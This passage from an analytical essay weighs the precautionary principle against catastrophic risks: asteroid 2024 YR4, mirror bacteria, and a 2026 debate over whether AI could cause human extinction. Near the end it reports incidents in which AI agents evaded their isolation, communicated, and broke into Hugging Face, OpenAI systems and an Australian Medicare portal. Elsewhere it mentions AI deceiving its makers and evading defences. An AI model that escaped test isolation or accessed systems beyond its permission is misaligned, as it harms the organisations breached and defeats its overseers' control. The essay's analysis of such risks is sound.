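Pinker's more serious objection is that reacting to a false alarm can itself be catastrophic. He gives two examples. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this imaginary "missile gap" helped set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because President George W. Bush and others warned that Saddam Hussein might be building nuclear weapons. The invaders found none, and the war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

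In both cases, though, checking the warning was a much cheaper option than acting on it. By September 1961 American intelligence agencies, using satellite photographs, had concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In March 2003 the head of the United Nations weapons inspectors said that they needed months, not years, to finish their main remaining tasks in Iraq. These false alarms are therefore a much stronger argument for checking warnings before acting than for ignoring them.

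The philosopher Neil Manson made the same objection in a more general form in 2002. He considered a rule that people should stop any activity that might lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely. By that rule, people should cut greenhouse gas emissions, because warming might be catastrophic. But steep cuts might wreck the economy, and the unrest that followed might end in nuclear war, so by the same rule people should not cut emissions.

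The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option, including both regulating and not regulating, because every option carries risks. For example, strict testing keeps harmful drugs off the market, but people can die while they wait for a good one. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

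The threshold formula can include this kind of risk. Let k be the probability that the precaution itself causes extinction. Someone who takes the precaution now has an expected loss of C + (1 − e)pL + kL, ignoring the tiny chance that both disasters happen. The precaution is worth taking when this is less than pL, or

p > C/(eL) + k/e

In the earlier example, the first term is 1 in 8,000 and e is a tenth. If the precaution has a 1-in-80,000 chance of causing extinction, k/e is also 1 in 8,000, so the threshold doubles to 1 in 4,000.

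A larger L shrinks the first term but has no effect on the second. Even if the loss is infinite, the precaution is worth taking only if it prevents more risk than it creates. This is a serious problem for strict rules like those of Jonas and Taleb, since anyone who refuses to accept even a tiny chance of extinction must apply the same standard to the precaution. Defenders of a precaution also can't answer a worry about its dangers by pointing to how much is at stake.

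Defenders of precaution reply that the two risks are seldom equally credible. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower rule, under which people should plan for the worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and face an unacceptable outcome if they take it. They should also consider only realistic outcomes. This condition excludes Manson's chain of events from emission cuts to nuclear war, unless somebody can give good reasons to expect each step.

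Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, proposed a consistency test, which applies the same standard of evidence to the dangers of a precaution as to the dangers it is meant to prevent. If the possibility of a bad outcome is enough to justify a ban, the possibility that the ban will cause something equally bad is enough to stop it. If the ban's supporters have to show a plausible mechanism for the harm they fear, its opponents have to show one for the harm the ban might cause. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes when nobody can assign probabilities to them, as long as governments consider the costs and any new risks.

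These replies answer the claim that precaution always contradicts itself. But deciding which scenarios are realistic means roughly judging how probable they are, so the rule no longer avoids probability. Like Jonas's rule, it also gives no clear answer when both dangers are realistic.

### The asteroid that missed

Precautions look best when they are cheap, unlikely to do harm, and easy to stop. The response to the asteroid 2024 YR4 met all three conditions. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on December 27, 2024, and astronomers soon found that it might hit the earth on December 22, 2032. At about 60 metres across, it could have devastated a city but was far too small to threaten humanity. It is still a useful example because the public could watch the estimated probability of impact change almost daily.

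By late January 2025, the chance that the asteroid would hit Earth in 2032 had passed 1%. It peaked at 3.1% on February 18, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Within a week it had fallen to about 1 in 25,000, and astronomers have since ruled out an impact that year. The chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon rose to 4.3%, until observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled that out too.

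When an asteroid is going to miss, the estimated chance of an impact usually rises and then suddenly falls, so this pattern doesn't show that astronomers panicked and then admitted a mistake. Early observations leave a long line of places where the asteroid could be on the day it might hit. The earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if it is on a line a million kilometres long and every place on the line is equally likely, the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. New observations shorten the line. If it shrinks to 400,000 kilometres and the earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. Once the earth is no longer on the line, the chance drops to practically zero.

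Neither the rise in the probability nor its later fall was a sign that the astronomers had been careless. If they are well calibrated, about 97 out of 100 asteroids that reach a 3% chance of impact will miss. They also could not have avoided the alarm by predicting that the number would fall, because an estimate of 3% already allows for the likely fall to zero and the unlikely rise to 100%. If they had known that it would fall, they should have given a lower estimate from the start.

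Responding to the alarm took few resources. Observatories gave up some telescope time, and an international group of space agencies planned to meet again in the spring to consider a mission to the asteroid if the chance of impact was still above 1%, so nobody had to decide in January whether to build a spacecraft. Fineberg recommended the same approach for vaccines, with a separate decision at each stage. Space agencies also explained in advance that the estimated chance of impact would probably rise before it fell, so people who had followed the story had less reason to feel misled.

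### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and life mainly uses one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, are made almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

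Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might barely respond to mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and microbes that limit natural bacteria probably could not infect or digest mirror ones. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop them. One objection is that they would starve, because most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness, and that some natural bacteria can live on those alone.

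There were good reasons to take the warning about mirror life seriously. It described a specific mechanism, and some of the scientists who gave it had given up their own work towards creating mirror cells. It also came early, since they thought that creating a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would require a large investment. They recommended that nobody create one or fund attempts to do so unless strong evidence showed that mirror life would be safe.

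Heeding the warning would cost little because nobody depends on mirror bacteria, whereas a pause in AI development would affect products that more than a billion people use. Suppose the ban costs $1 billion in lost research and halves the risk. With L at $8 quadrillion, the threshold is 1 in 4 million. Scientists can lift the ban if the fear proves unfounded, having lost some years of work. But if they create the bacteria and the fear proves correct, nobody may be able to remove them from the soil and the oceans. Manson's objection is weak here because it is hard to see how not making a mirror bacterium could realistically cause a catastrophe.

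UNESCO's bioethics committee has also recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed the harder question of how far short of a complete cell they should stop. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the original warning included no call to stop making them. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make it much easier to produce large mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell.

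A ban on mirror ribosomes would therefore cost more than a ban on mirror bacteria alone. If it meant losing $50 billion worth of medicines and removed another tenth of the risk, the danger would have to exceed 1 in 16,000 to justify it, which is 250 times the threshold for banning the bacteria. Someone who put the danger at 1 in 100,000 should then support the ban on mirror bacteria and oppose the one on mirror ribosomes.

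## The dispute over warnings that AI could cause extinction

Warnings about AI are harder to weigh than the warning about mirror bacteria because the precautions require giving up much more, and informed people's estimates of the danger differ by a factor of hundreds.

### September to November 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He warned in a post on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He had worked in the industry for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger backed him the next day with his estimate of more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence behave as intended. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, by the cognitive scientist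 Gary Marcus (2026), quotes Hubinger's full post. The British magazine Prospect reported that the Nobel prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

Coxon and Hubinger made different claims, which many people merged. Coxon reported what his colleagues thought could happen by about 2030 and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability for the ten years to 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) criticises "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030", a claim neither of them had made. If everyone is alive in January 2031, Hubinger's forecast period will still have more than five years left.

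Other researchers had already resigned over the same fear. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists several, starting with Hinton, who left Google in 2023. It suggests that people may have paid more attention this time because an AI had just solved a famous problem in mathematics, or because OpenAI's systems had broken into another company in July. Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for anyone working on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies agreed with him.

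Mueller was one of many critics who thought the alarm unjustified. Marcus accepted that Coxon could testify to what people inside the companies believed, but saw little reason to think those people understood the world outside their field. This objection is fair, because the resignation was good evidence that the fear is sincere but weak evidence that it is correct.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, objected to the numbers themselves. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes him as saying that extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", because they all depend on critical assumptions that nobody can test. In 2025 he and his colleagues studied how AI might kill everyone through nuclear weapons, diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They wrote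 that such threats "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting to cause extinction would have to overcome significant constraints.

"Prophecy" is a reasonable word for a number given without a calculation, and Hubinger's post contained none. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such figures for similar reasons. But Vermeer's objection doesn't support a low number either. Anyone who puts the risk below 1 in 8,000 must also rely on untestable assumptions, such as how capable AI will be in 2036 and who will control it. RAND's study of particular methods is more useful, since extinction is less likely if those methods are hard to carry out. The study is less reassuring about an AI that is much better than people at overcoming constraints.

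### Pinker and Alexander

On September 20, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. Alexander answered with his own open letter, and Pinker published a much longer essay on November 23.

Pinker and Alexander disagree less about present dangers than the tone of their exchange suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI systems seriously, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his letter. He wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. In June, Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, and he wants better safety research and international agreements to slow AI down. Pinker considers most AI extinction scenarios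 preposterous. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire of the dispute, quotes him dismissing the odds as "moods with decimal points".

Pinker was already making his main objection to the probabilities in 2023. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he complained that people who fear extinction by AI build a long chain of reasoning by adding one dubious assumption after another. Long chains do make a conclusion less likely. If extinction required eight independent assumptions to be true, each as likely to be true as false, its chance would be 1 in 256, or 0.39%.

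That is far below Alexander's 20%, but almost exactly the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and still well above the threshold for the $100 billion precaution. It would take 13 such assumptions to bring the chance below 1 in 8,000. The assumptions are probably not independent. An AI that could deceive its makers would probably also be good at evading their defences, so the second assumption is more likely if the first is true. There may also be several routes to disaster. But some of the assumptions may be well under 50% likely, and Pinker evidently thinks so.

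Pinker also suggested that people bet on predictions that someone can check. A bet on extinction is possible if the doubter pays first. Suppose he pays $1,000 now, and the worried person repays him in 2036 if humanity is still here. At 4% interest, a doubter who sees no risk would want at least $1,480 back. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could promise up to $1,645. But a disagreement of one percentage point about interest rates would matter almost as much as their disagreement about extinction, so the bet would reveal little. Bets on what AI will be able to do next year are much more informative, though they test a different belief.

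### The record of the warners

People who doubt warnings about AI often cite GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

The warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, but OpenAI had not suggested that the model might kill everyone, so the episode is poor evidence about extinction warnings. The precaution also did little harm, since other researchers only had to wait nine months for the full model. People have since used better models for a great deal of spam and fraud. In September 2026 OpenAI again held back a model over safety concerns, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

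The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, went further in March 2023 with an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. This was the letter that Bailey opposed. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that it drew more than 30,000 signatories and strong criticism from people who work on AI policy. The leading companies did not pause, and no catastrophe followed.

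The letter's signatories wanted time to develop safety rules before more powerful systems arrived. They did not predict a catastrophe within six months, or say how powerful a system would have to be before they expected trouble.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, does give dates. In one ending, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, remarks that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, and that it was only about six weeks away. But in the scenario, 2027 is when AI overtakes human researchers, three years before the killing.

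Even the earlier date was a weaker prediction than the title suggests, because the most likely date can still be unlikely. A football fan who correctly names 1–1 as the most likely score will still be wrong about most matches. Pinker acknowledges that the authors' medians, the dates by which they gave the event an even chance, were somewhat later. If AI still can't outperform human researchers by the mid-2030s, the forecast will have been badly wrong about the speed of AI progress. If it can, and everyone is alive, that will be some evidence against the ending in which everyone dies, though the authors also wrote an ending in which people survive.

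People who warn that AI could cause extinction have so far made few failed predictions of it, mostly because the dates they gave have not yet arrived. This defends their record much less well than correct predictions would.

### The record of the doubters

Predictions that AI would stall have been tested more often. In his open letter, Alexander reviews Pinker's predictions from 2019 onward. In 2022 both took part in a long argument about whether making language models larger would make them more intelligent. Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could fail to add one trophy to two. Alexander says he predicted that later models would stop making such mistakes, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls a similar division, with him and Alexander more impressed by what GPT-3 could do and Pinker and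 Marcus more impressed by its blunders.

In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI models couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He doubted that they would improve exponentially. He has since admitted that he underestimated how capable they would become, and that he hadn't expected companies to release them so recklessly.

Marcus made a more detailed case in the summer of 2025, which he quotes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He thought that forecasts of human-level AI within two or three years didn't "even pass the sniff test", because models failed at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. Two of his other main reasons were that he was hard-pressed to find any field in which models acted without human help, and that he saw no evidence they could outcompete human scientists. Both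 look weak now, because little more than a year later an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Marcus's forecast runs until 2028, so he could still be right that some of the weaknesses he listed will remain.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Other people have overestimated it. According to Prospect, some of the researchers who founded the field in the 1950s expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades.

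If failed predictions of doom count against people who warn about AI, failed predictions that AI progress would stall should also count against people who doubt the warnings. Progress could still slow down, but since 2019 Alexander's default assumption, that each generation of models will be better than the last unless there is a good reason to think otherwise, has had a much better record than the claim that the latest generation is close to the limit.

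### Why capability is a separate question

Let c be the chance that AI surpasses people at nearly everything by 2036, and d the chance that, if it does, it kills everyone by the same date. The chance that a superhuman AI causes extinction by 2036 is then cd.

Suppose a sceptic puts c at 20% and d at 2%, so that she estimates the risk at 0.4%. If she raises c to 80% after seeing how often people have underestimated AI, her estimate quadruples to 1.6%, still far below Hubinger's figure. To reach 10%, she would also have to raise d to 12.5%, and a model's success in mathematics gives her no reason to do that.

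Nearly all the successful predictions in this dispute are about c. Someone who has correctly predicted a reservoir's height every spring deserves to be believed about next spring's height, but people also have to examine the dam to know whether it will hold.

Marcus's strongest argument is about d. He accepts that superintelligent machines will presumably exist one day. But he argues that even if they wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every human being, and he has never seen a convincing explanation. He considers this the weakest part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Marcus's mistakes about capability don't refute that criticism. However, a missing explanation is only moderately reassuring when the attacker is supposed to be cleverer than the person asking for it, just as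 a weak chess player can know she will lose to a grandmaster without being able to name the moves.

The comparison with chess has a weakness, because a grandmaster starts with the same pieces as his opponent, while an AI would start without factories, armies or power stations. It would need to obtain them or persuade people to use theirs on its behalf.

Evidence about capability has some bearing on d. Pinker argues that any intelligence is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it depends on knowledge that only observation and experiment can provide. If so, an AI might be excellent at mathematics but very bad at taking over the world. Alexander replies that models have improved at almost everything together, from translation to planning. He cites research in which a single general factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores. If he is right, doubters lose one reason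 for a low d. Pinker's point about experiments still matters, because a machine that had to test a weapon or build a factory would need time, and people might notice.

### What the July break-in can show

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing many AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some of OpenAI's own systems. Singal reports that OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. An outside organisation, METR, investigated, but OpenAI restricted what it could examine.

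Singal sees the break-in as a low-stakes example of what people warning about AI had long predicted, that machines would cause harm without malice by pursuing a task single-mindedly. The Los Angeles Times column blames people for the break-in. It reports that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards that would have prevented the break-in, and quotes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who faults "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

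Both accounts can be true. If a factory owner removes the guard from a saw, he is to blame for any injury, but the saw is still dangerous. People fear AI partly because humans are careless, so evidence of carelessness hardly makes a disaster less likely. Because the safeguards were missing, though, the incident shows less about models that have them.

How much the incident should change anyone's estimate depends on how surprising it would be if AI posed no threat of extinction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the threat is real. She also thinks an incident like this was almost certain to happen by now if the threat is real, and had a one in three chance of happening if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to about 3%. If she instead agrees with Mitchell that careless testing would have led to much the same result either way, her estimate should hardly change.

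The incident is mainly evidence against the view that AI agents would never break out of a test or work together in ways their makers hadn't planned. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could stop an AI that was trying to kill everyone. One company's staff detected this attack, and nobody died.

Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws a different lesson from another break-in. On June 18 an OpenAI agent gained access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI told the government 12 weeks later, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's health records. Korman considers this an ordinary security failure and thinks people who warn of extinction make such failures more likely. He argues that they imagine a superintelligence that can bypass any control, so they put their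 hopes in alignment (giving AI the right goals) and neglect the controls.

Korman is right that a definition can't settle whether real systems will escape their controls. Engineers have to find that out by testing. But people can fear extinction without neglecting security, and those who think alignment might fail have an extra reason to want strong security. Isolating tests properly and reporting break-ins within days would be worthwhile on either view.

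A count of AI incidents is a poor measure of extinction risk. Shendruk cites a database of more than 1,600 harms or near-harms from AI, including a self-driving car that struck a child and a fraud that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. The total grows as more people use AI and as more of them report problems. It would be more informative to know whether AI agents break their developers' rules more or less often per task as they become more capable, and how long people take to notice.

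### What a slowdown would cost

A slowdown would delay whatever good AI is going to do. Suppose that AI will soon raise the world's income by 10%, or about $12 trillion a year, and prevent one death in ten, or about 6 million a year. At $1 million per life, a year's delay costs $18 trillion. With L at $8 quadrillion, whether the delay is worth it depends on how much of the risk it removes:

| Share of the risk removed by a year's delay | Action threshold |
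|---|---|
| 1% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 2.25% |
| 50% | 0.45% |

The superforecasters' 0.38% is too low to justify the delay in any row. The tournament experts' 3% and Hubinger's figure of just over 10% justify it in the last two rows. Even Alexander's 20% is too low in the first row. All these people could agree to pay for the $100 billion precaution despite their different estimates, but they couldn't all agree to the delay.

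Both sets of figures are guesses. If AI will cure ageing, as Bostrom assumes, a year's delay does far more harm, and if future generations count, extinction is far worse. The delay lowers the risk only if people use the time well. Amodei argues for slowing down to give work on safety time to catch up. A pause in which nobody did that work would mostly postpone the danger.

Alexander supports a worldwide pause but opposes demanding that companies and countries stop on their own while others carry on. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises and disputes his case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander argues that if the companies most concerned about safety stop, or their most worried employees leave, the remaining developers may be less careful. The delay would then be short, and the risk might even rise.

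Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. He also thinks that quitting in public obviously works. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, in which he describes the weeks after Coxon left, offers some support for this. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, and about six came through with urgent questions. Lawmakers' attention still falls far short of an enforceable agreement, and Alexander's objection applies if no agreement follows.

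Some restrictions could also slow safety research. *Against doom and pause AI*, by segyges, argues that banning open-source AI would hamper researchers who need models they can examine and modify. Exempting this research from a slowdown would avoid some of that harm, but open models also help people who want to remove a model's safeguards.

### Did the alarm speed up the race?

Marcus thinks the people warning of extinction have already made things worse. He argues that those who announced that human-level AI was near gave the companies free publicity and convinced investors and governments that the technology was decisive. He writes that venture capitalists put in billions more after every warning of extinction, and he calls this an own goal because most of the people giving the warnings wanted AI to slow down. He adds that none of the safety research they paid for has produced a working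 solution to the central problem.

Other critics suspect that the companies spread the alarm to advertise their products or to bring in rules that would shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives good reasons to reject this. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Several people have given up large sums to leave the companies and speak out. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

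But Marcus's complaint is about the effects of the alarm, so it stands even if the people raising the alarm are sincere. Alexander's history even supports it. If Amodei feared superintelligence in 2013 and went on to run one of the companies racing to build it, his fear didn't keep him out of the race. Pinker also finds it ironic that many of the people driving the rush to release new models came from the group that had warned about it.

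It is much harder to show that the race would have been slower without the warnings. Investors had an ordinary reason to be interested, since Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, although it lost more than $8 billion. Google and other large companies were working on AI anyway. Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, which would be odd if the companies thought such talk attracted customers. Marcus does not estimate how much money the warnings brought in, and doing so would be difficult.

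The size of the stakes can't justify the warnings if he is right about the direction, for the same reason that it couldn't justify a precaution that might itself cause extinction. If the alarm brought superintelligence forward by a year, and losing that year of preparation raised the risk by a tenth, the alarm would have to remove more than 9% of that higher risk, through safety research, regulation or a slowdown, to do any good on balance. The slowdown that Amodei proposed in September might achieve that, but only if his competitors keep to it.
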